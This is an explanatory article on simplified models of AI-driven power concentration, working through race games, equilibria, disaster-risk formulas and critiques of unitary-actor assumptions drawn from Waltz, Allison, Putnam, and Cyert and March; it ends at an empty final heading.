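# Simplified models of AI power concentration: single actors, fixed capabilities and rational choice

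## What do models of AI power concentration predict, and what do they simplify?

Models of AI power concentration are simplified accounts, some mathematical and some verbal, of how advanced artificial intelligence could shift economic, military or political power towards one state, one firm or a small group of people. Analysts build them because they cannot yet observe the situation that worries them. Many of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Other models concern superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Most models treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker, assume that its capabilities are constant or grow by a set rule, and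 assume that it does whatever best serves its aims.

### Power and its concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist, adapting a definition by the sociologist Max Weber. They describe power concentration as a process in which one actor or a small group comes to control a much larger share of economic, military or political power.

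Power concentration is a matter of degree. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, which is already a high concentration of one kind of economic power. But a large share of the chip market does not by itself disempower most people, so it falls short of what they call extreme concentration. For that, AI has to let an actor acquire power, the actor has to use that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement has to become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

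A common term for the extreme end of the scale is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) quotes the definition, which is a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let an actor achieve "complete world domination". The term describes what the actor could do, so a state might hold such an advantage and never use it. An analyst who predicts domination from the advantage alone is therefore making an assumption about the actor's motives. Stead and Hobbs, by contrast, count a case as extreme only when the actor exercises its power over others.

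Discussions of the subject also tend to conflate three outcomes: one state dominating other states, one firm dominating a market, and a small group seizing control inside a state or firm. The third can happen even if that state or firm gains no advantage over its rivals. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which all three happen together. A company called Apex AI pulls ahead of its competitors, its executives come to steer a government council through the AI systems that advise it, and the American economy triples while other nations stagnate.

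Each outcome can also occur alone. A firm could sell most of the world's AI and still obey courts and regulators. A country could outgrow every other and still hold free elections. A small group could take over a government and still not control most of the world, since, according to 80,000 Hours, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1%. A claim that one outcome leads to another therefore needs its own argument. According to 80,000 Hours, a country or company that outgrows the rest of the world leaves power with a handful of people if it was highly centralised to begin with or if somebody seizes control of it afterwards.

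### Four families of model

In a race game, several competitors try to build a powerful AI first, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early version with rival development teams, and Abraham and colleagues use two countries. These games usually predict that competitors will give up safety for speed when winning is worth much more than coming second. They assume concentration more than they predict it, because the large prize for the winner is one of their assumptions. They mainly predict how much risk the players will take to win it.

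Deterrence arguments predict that no one will gain dominance through AI. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will disable a rival's threatening project. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from covert sabotage through cyberattacks to physical strikes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see a danger if projects become so well protected that only the threat of missiles still works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces the underlying worry to Thucydides and to later writers who saw uneven growth and shifting power as a cause of war.

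Growth models with a leader and a follower track how the gap between two economies changes. Sytsma's model has two broad outcomes. Either forces such as the spread of technology close the gap, or economic feedback widens it until the follower cannot restore the balance, a condition he calls a decisive economic advantage.

Analyses of seizures of power focus on what happens inside a state or firm, and they are mostly verbal rather than mathematical. Heads of state have historically relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could weaken or displace that coalition. The prediction is only that such a seizure is possible. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, but argues that a small group with a large AI workforce might manage one even there.

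### Expected utility and Nash equilibrium

Race games and some of the work on sabotage and deterrence are based on two ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Utility is a number that represents how much an actor values an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a three-in-four chance of a utility of 10 and a one-in-four chance of 2 has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so an actor who maximises expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed utility of 7. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

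Abraham and colleagues' game uses both ideas. Two countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. In this version, which uses numbers invented for illustration, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2, because the loser still adopts the technology later. If the countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. If either or both accelerate, each country loses 1 because catastrophe becomes more likely. The first number in each cell is Country 1's expected utility and the second is Country 2's.

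| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 stays at baseline, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by accelerating in either case. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Mutual acceleration is a Nash equilibrium because a country that slowed down alone would drop from 5 to 3. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either country could move from 6 to 7 by accelerating alone. This structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar result in a one-round game between the United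 States and China, where cooperation would bring the most growth but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, mutual restraint still gives each country 6, but a country that accelerates against a restrained rival gets only 5, so it has no reason to accelerate. Mutual acceleration, at 3 each, also remains an equilibrium, because a country that held back alone would get 1. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Both outcomes are stable, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the countries will reach. That depends on whether each believes the other will hold back.

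The type of game depends on the winner's payoff A, the loser's payoff B, the shared cost c and the chance x that a country wins when it holds back and its rival accelerates. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is less than c. With the numbers above, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes type at c = 2.

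Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about payoffs, among people who make similar assumptions about the players. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational and put survival first, and that superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if it can trust the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also identifies conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest.

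### The three simplifications

A unitary actor is a state or firm that a model represents as one decision-maker with one set of beliefs and preferences. A country's defence minister may want AI quickly, its finance minister may want it cheaply, and its leading laboratory may want to sell it abroad. A unitary model leaves out these differences and has the state rank the options as one person would. Abraham and colleagues explicitly make this simplification, leaving out the tactics of individual firms and assuming that countries guide them. This may be reasonable for a study of rivalry between states. But a model whose smallest unit is the state cannot represent a small group seizing control inside one, so the absence of that outcome from the model is not evidence that it is unlikely.

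A model can treat AI capabilities as static in three ways. It can fix their level, as an analyst does who sees that one firm leads another by six months and assumes the lead will stay the same for the next five years. Armstrong and colleagues also fix the level, by giving each team a random capability that doesn't change during the race. A model can instead fix the law of growth, so that capability doubles every year, for example, whatever a country or its rivals do. Or it can fix the rate at which capability becomes power, so that a system twice as good always brings twice the military strength, whether the whole army uses it or it sits in a laboratory.

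A model can avoid one of these simplifications and still make another. Sytsma's model lets capability grow and treats how widely the economy uses it as a separate quantity. But he lists constant parameters among the model's limitations, because relationships such as the one between wider use and better systems could themselves strengthen over time. Abraham and colleagues assume that the winner gets the same prize however it uses AGI. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them through the economy. If so, the same capability could give the two countries different amounts of power.

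Rational optimisation is the assumption that an actor picks the option with the highest expected value, given its beliefs and preferences. In the table, Country 1 does this when it chooses 7 over 6. A government that cared only about human survival could also satisfy the assumption, since it does not require selfishness. Real decision-makers can fall short of rational optimisation in several ways, which are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies.

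An actor's aims may be inconsistent. If a government prefers speed to safety, safety to low spending, and low spending to speed, then whichever it chooses, it would prefer another. It therefore has no best option, and more information would not give it one.

Actors may have false beliefs. An actor can optimise perfectly on a false belief, but many models also assume that the players' beliefs are accurate, or at least shared. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, and suggest that later work explore differing perceptions. False beliefs can change the outcome. If two countries believe that the cost of accelerating is 1 when it is really 3, both accelerate and end with 3 each. Restraint would have given them 6 each, and would have been stable if they had known the true cost.

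Decision-makers may also consider too few options. A ministry with two plans may adopt the first that looks good enough and never evaluate a third, such as a pact with inspections. It can then miss the best option even if its aims are consistent and its beliefs about both plans are correct. Bounded rationality means choice under limited information, time and computing ability.

### Whether an assumption is false, and whether that changes the conclusion

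All three simplifications are literally false. States are not single actors, capabilities change, and no cabinet weighs every option. But every model, in this field or any other, makes some false assumptions, so a critic also has to show that correcting the assumption changes the conclusion.

In the two-country game, a false unitary assumption can leave the result unchanged or reverse it. Suppose the assumption is false because the leading firm in each country, not the government, sets the pace. The firm values the prizes as its government does but counts only a third of the shared cost, because most of the harm from any catastrophe would fall on other people. If the full cost is 1, the firms accelerate, as the governments would have. If the full cost is 3, the governments could have settled on restraint, but the firms count a cost of only 1 and accelerate.

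Modellers sometimes test whether their conclusions survive a change of assumptions, which is called robustness analysis. In his main model, Sytsma assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, which he acknowledges is a strong claim. When he reworks the equations with imperfect substitution, a decisive economic advantage can still arise, though the gap may open at a different pace. The assumption therefore matters little to whether such an advantage is possible, but it matters more to forecasts of when it would arrive.

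A model can also make the wrong prediction because an assumption is slightly off. In the game above, acceleration is the only equilibrium when the shared cost is 1.9, but restraint is also stable when it is 2.1. No one can estimate the danger of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

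## How does a basic AI race model use all three simplifications?

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* makes all three simplifications and is simple enough to solve by hand. Armstrong and colleagues released the paper as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. Several later race models build on this model.

### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how quickly it could build the AI without precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.

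The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, because no other team finishes. A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a utility of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

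The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons all precautions raises its score by at most 1. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so cutting corners seldom changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team could overtake the strongest by taking enough risk.

### Solving the game when no team knows its capability

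In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real AI research, where organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. Because every team is in the same position, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in which all teams choose the same s.

We can find it by considering one team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay at s. Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if its best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of about ε/μ. A win has an expected utility of s and a loss has (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win adds es. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

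The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now has a success probability that is lower by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so that no team wants to change its safety:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula would give a safety level of 1 or more, so every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

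If two teams start at complete safety, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5. That gain is worth about 0.0067, while the added risk of disaster takes away 0.005, so both teams make the cut. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because a win is more likely to end in disaster. At s = 0.75, the gain from another such cut has dropped to 0.005, equal to the loss, so neither team wants to cut further and the risk of disaster is 25%.

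### Why more information can raise the risk

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. In the example this is x/2. Weaker teams take more risk because they rarely win, so they lose little by making their wins more dangerous. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same as when no team knew any capabilities, and every weaker team chooses a lower level. A team's score is x − x/2 = x/2, which rises with capability, so the most capable team always wins.

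When μ is below en − e + 1, the disaster risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). In the example, the winner's capability averages 1 and its safety level averages 0.5, so the risk is 50%.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety depends on the capability gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to drop its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be less than s − Δ if it won, compared with (1 − e)s if it lost, so overtaking isn't worthwhile when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least e, and the most capable team wins here too.

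Averaged over all possible gaps, and with μ at least e, the disaster risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

When μ is below e, the last term drops out, so the example gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.0185, or about 52%. The danger comes from close races, because a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

The formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams.

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
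|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 55% | 80% | 70% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public information is much more dangerous than private information when capability matters a lot, as in the second row. Under private information, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too. Under public information, it takes large risks whenever a single rival is close behind, which is more likely. In the third row, private information is more dangerous than public information, which can happen when both capability and enmity are low.

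The comparison between private and public information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-state version, so a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. As m approaches infinity, the public-information game becomes Armstrong and colleagues' game. In their plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, the reassurance of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the danger of learning that it is close. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

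So whether governments should reveal their AI capabilities depends on how much luck there is in AI research, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. They illustrate the value of openness with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned that it was ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This case fits the model, but a few cases chosen as illustrations can't test it.

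### Where each simplification enters

Each team is a unitary actor because it has one safety level, one utility function and one attitude to its rivals. Later researchers have rerun the model with internally divided states.

Capability is fixed, so a team can't improve by hiring, copying a rival or using its own AI for research. The reward is also fixed, so a successful winner gets a utility of 1 whether its capability was 0.2 or 1.5.

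The model uses rational optimisation in two ways. Each team maximises expected utility, and the Nash equilibrium also requires each team to predict the others' choices correctly. To do that, the teams need to know n, μ and e, and exactly how likely a disaster is at each safety level. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to one another, but they calculate only the equilibrium, not the steps that might lead to it.

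Armstrong and colleagues name four refinements in a footnote. Information about capability could be uncertain, enmity could differ between pairs of teams, teams could be unsure about safety levels and outcomes, and a dynamic process could replace the jump to equilibrium. None of the four requires a team to have internal disagreements or a capability that grows. In the abstract of the 2016 version, they qualify their practical advice with the words "Should these results persist in more realistic models".

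### Disaster risk and the single winner

Like other race games, the model calculates a disaster risk and assumes a single winner. The race doesn't affect which team wins. With no information, all teams choose the same safety level, so the most capable team wins. That team also wins with private or public information, and it would have won if every team had taken complete precautions. In the main example, the teams accept a 25% to 52% risk of disaster without changing their ranking. Still, no team can restore its precautions alone without lowering its chance of winning.

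In the model, concentration instead raises the risk of disaster, through enmity. Losing is worse when the winner keeps everything, so the teams take more risks to avoid it. Bova and colleagues use this to study a windfall clause, under which firms commit to donating part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms value donated money as much as money they keep, pledging half the prize reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.5. In the two-team example, the disaster risk then falls from 52% to 30% with public information, and from 25% to zero with no information. That assumption is generous, and the benefit shrinks if firms would rather keep the money.

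Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging groups to merge, because having fewer teams reduces the risk of disaster in most versions of the model. With no information, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, the risk is 70% with five teams and 25% with two. But a merger also puts AI in fewer hands, and the model leaves out any harm a successful winner might do to people outside the race. The model can therefore support merging as a way to prevent accidents, but not as a way to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

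*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach AGI.

### Races in which firms can respond to each other

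In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also uses a one-shot game and lists a dynamic version as future work.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow AI development without government intervention. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0, a pause, to 1, which they call racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research advances separately at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead, a disaster could happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) stays constant or rises as its lead over safety research grows.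 A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm's research led to it.

Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms can race or pace, which means advancing at speed g so that capability never gets ahead of safety. Each firm's profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth, so both are better off pacing if the hazard is larger than this.

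If a leading firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so slowing from 1 to g reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α. This is more than (1 − g)(α − β), so the hazard must be larger for the leader to slow down alone.

The two thresholds create three ranges. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | Example | Which patterns are equilibria? |
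|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

These are equilibria in which each firm bases its speed only on the current state of capability and safety. If the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

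In the middle range, the firms can end up racing even though neither wants to. With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead would get only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, so it races too. As in the coordination game of Abraham and colleagues, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a game where each player commits to always-safe or always-unsafe development.

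Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because there is less to gain from getting ahead of it. At g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes an equilibrium at some hazards where racing was previously the only equilibrium.

The two equilibria also affect concentration differently. If both firms race, they move at the same speed, so the leader's capability gap stays constant. With the numbers above, a firm that is 0.1 ahead earns about 35% more than its rival for as long as the race lasts. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader waits for it unless safety research is too far behind, in which case the leader may race forever. Neither equilibrium widens the lead, because the model assumes that both firms have the same top speed. This result is therefore not evidence that real leaders can't pull away.

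### Deployment lags and what firms can observe

Firms often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices, and by then it leads by (1 − g)L.

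If the hazard is below the lower threshold, pacing isn't an equilibrium at any lag. If it is above the upper threshold, pacing is possible at every lag. If it is between the two and never rises above the upper one, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.6 time units. The numbers are only illustrative, so these units don't correspond to months. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

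Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the firms, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which applies to a static game where teams learn about capabilities before making one irreversible choice. In the dynamic game, firms observe what their rivals do and can respond, so they can reward a rival that slows down and punish one that speeds up, a benefit that an analyst using only the static game would miss.

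Even then, faster disclosure doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational and would each stop if the other did. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

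### What the dynamic models still assume

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* only partly relaxes the static assumption. Capability grows and firms choose how fast, but a year of full-speed research always adds the same amount, no matter how capable the AI doing the research has become. Capability also affects profits through a fixed formula, and safety research advances at a speed neither firm can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, lists a similar fixed rate of safety learning among its limitations.

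Each firm is still a single decision-maker that maximises profit, knows the hazard and plays an equilibrium strategy. It also cares about a disaster only because it would end the firm's own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes the fixed law of growth by letting AI speed up AI research. By the end of the period it models, research goes ten times as fast with the same computing power. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power they devote to research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. The model takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario rather than estimating them. Each lab must keep the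 same research share throughout, so it can't respond to its rivals during the race.

Gan attributes most of the extra risk from racing to the contest for a commercial prize. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The figure falls to 69% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. But Gan assumes a racing speed at which labs devote half their computing power to research, and sets their sensitivity to the contest to match it. The strength of the contest therefore depends on that assumption.

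## When can a state or a firm be treated as one actor?

Race models give each team one safety level, or each firm one speed, although many people inside the team or firm may want something else. Some theorists think this simplification does little harm because pressure from rivals, a chain of command or internal procedures can make a group's members act together.

### Arguments for the assumption

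The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for ignoring what happens inside states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). According to *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009), his theory assumes that states are the key actors in a system with no authority above them, and that their main aim is to survive. States that neglect their security suffer for it, and others copy whatever works. If this pressure is strong enough, a democracy and a dictatorship with the same rivals should behave alike, so an analyst doesn't need to study the internal politics of either.

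Waltz did not think new weapons would end this competition. In a later article, he called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change of their kind in history, but held that states still had to provide for their own security. The same reasoning would apply to AI, unless AI made one state strong enough to rule the others. That state would then be an authority above the rest, and Waltz's theory would no longer describe the world.

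This argument is not enough to support race models, which predict what a particular player will choose. Waltz wanted to explain recurring patterns, such as the way states balance against a strong power, and he accepted that individual states often behave foolishly. Competition also can't improve states' behavior unless they have time to watch others fail and learn from it, and a race to AGI may happen only once. *Reckless States and Realism* concludes that Waltz's theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked so far.

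The main argument for treating a firm as one actor is that its managers can give orders. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms replace bargaining in a market with direction by a manager. For example, an AI company's chief executive can move computing power from the chatbot team to a new training run without buying it from the team, even if the team objects. Managers can also promote people who cooperate and dismiss people who don't, which gives employees a reason to act as if they shared the firm's aims.

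A group can also be unified without a boss. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs, has aims, and acts on its aims in the light of its beliefs. Its members can disagree, as long as its procedures keep its beliefs and aims consistent. Majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three officials agree that their country should sabotage a rival's AI project if and only if the rival is close to a breakthrough and sabotage would stop it. If one official believes both conditions hold, another believes only the first does, and the third believes only the second does, the majority will accept each condition but reject sabotage.

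| | Is the rival close? | Would sabotage work? | Should we sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for sabotage, but a majority also rejects sabotage. The officials could avoid this contradiction by voting only on the reasons and letting the decision follow from them. They would then order sabotage, although two of the three oppose it. List and Pettit use cases like this to show that a group can hold consistent views even when most of its members disagree with one of them. So the group may be one actor, but an analyst who polled the officials about sabotage would predict the wrong decision.

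### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains the blockade with three models.

The rational policy model treats the United States in the Cuban missile crisis as one actor that picked the best of several options. An invasion would have set American troops against 20,000 Soviet troops, and an air strike would have killed Russians and might have missed some missiles. A blockade was firmer than diplomacy, less dangerous than an attack, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The model predicts that a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its expected consequences get worse.

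The organisational process model treats government action as the output of large organisations that follow routines. The model helps to explain when Kennedy learned of the missiles. On 4 October, officials approved a flight over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly.

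Routines also affected Kennedy's options. At first he wanted a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead planned a large attack of at least 500 sorties and told him it couldn't guarantee more than 90% success with a small one, because its planners had classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts later found that moving them would take six days, and a small strike became an option again, but by then the blockade had begun. A single-actor model can describe this as a false belief held by the United States, but it can't explain why the Air Force formed that belief or why nobody checked it in time.

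The bureaucratic politics model treats decisions as the result of bargaining among officials, whose views often depend on their jobs. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's defence secretary, his brother and his speechwriter supported a blockade, while the military chiefs and the director of the CIA wanted an air strike. Allison argues that Kennedy paid attention to who supported each option and to their reasons, and that he trusted the blockade's supporters most. Under this model, a change of advisers can change a policy even if what the country stands to gain or lose stays the same, and bargaining will sometimes produce a policy that nobody wanted.

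The three models predict different responses to new evidence that an AI race is much more dangerous than governments had thought. On the rational policy model, governments would slow down. On the organisational model, their agencies would mostly continue what they were already doing, because organisations often keep programmes going after they stop being worthwhile. On the bureaucratic model, the response would depend on whether the leader trusted the officials who wanted to slow down.

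Some of Allison's evidence is open to dispute. According to public accounts, the Navy obeyed Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba. Allison infers from the reported positions of ships that it did not, but admits his reconstruction is partly speculative. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Stanford historian Bernstein argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book doesn't explain the crisis.

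The two alternative models also require information that outsiders rarely have about routines and private arguments. An analyst who studies a rival's secret AI programme may know roughly what the rival stands to gain but almost nothing about its committees. In that case a single-actor model may be the only usable one, though the analyst should have less confidence in its predictions.

### Agreements that a leader can't deliver

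In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with foreign governments but also need support at home from legislators, agencies, interest groups or voters. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would get this support a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose two countries are negotiating how to divide the 100 units of computing power that a treaty would allow for AI training. Country A's legislature will approve any treaty that gives A at least 30 units, and Country B's legislature requires at least 40 for B. A's share can therefore be anything from 30 to 60. If A's legislature demands 50, the range shrinks to 50 to 60. This helps A's negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything less. But if the legislature demands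 70, no treaty is possible, even if both leaders want one.

A leader may also break a promise unwillingly, because they can't get the agreement approved at home. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection". In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so. The threat of retaliation can discourage that kind of cheating, but it may not help a leader who lacks the votes.

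Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Putnam argues that neither this minority nor the foreign pressure could have succeeded alone. A single-actor model would treat each promise as a concession by the whole country and leave out the minority that wanted it.

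Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. A purely self-interested president would then have been tempted to do nothing, but Carter kept his promise. During the negotiations, the other leaders had worried more about whether he could keep it than about whether he would cheat.

We can't infer from one summit how often foreign pressure decides a domestic argument, and Putnam chose a case where it worked. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archival research on the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's theory. Still, some AI modellers accept that domestic politics could change their results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats nations as rational actors but lists this as a limitation, because an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years and so may favour short-term policies that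 conflict with the country's long-term interest.

### Firms as coalitions

Firms usually have a clearer chain of command than governments, but Richard Cyert and James March argued that even firms don't have a single aim. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The members bargain over targets for things like sales and profit, and the firm tries to do well enough on each instead of maximising one quantity. When targets conflict, the firm often deals with them one at a time. Cyert and March call this a quasi-resolution of conflict, and Allison applies the idea to government agencies.

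In an AI company of this kind, product managers might have a launch date to meet while safety staff had a list of tests to complete. The company would set its safety level in response to whichever problem had come up most recently, rather than by weighing the value of winning against the chance of disaster, as the teams in the basic race model do. After an accident, it would concentrate on safety until it met its safety targets, and after losing customers to a rival, it would concentrate on speed. Its caution could therefore change even if the race had not.

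Cyert and March also argue that in good times firms build up slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to keep the coalition together. A company with plenty of money can give its safety team more computing power without taking any from its product team. If funding falls, the two teams have to compete for resources. So a company that looks like one actor while its revenue is growing may stop looking like one when money is short.

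### A state with no consistent preference
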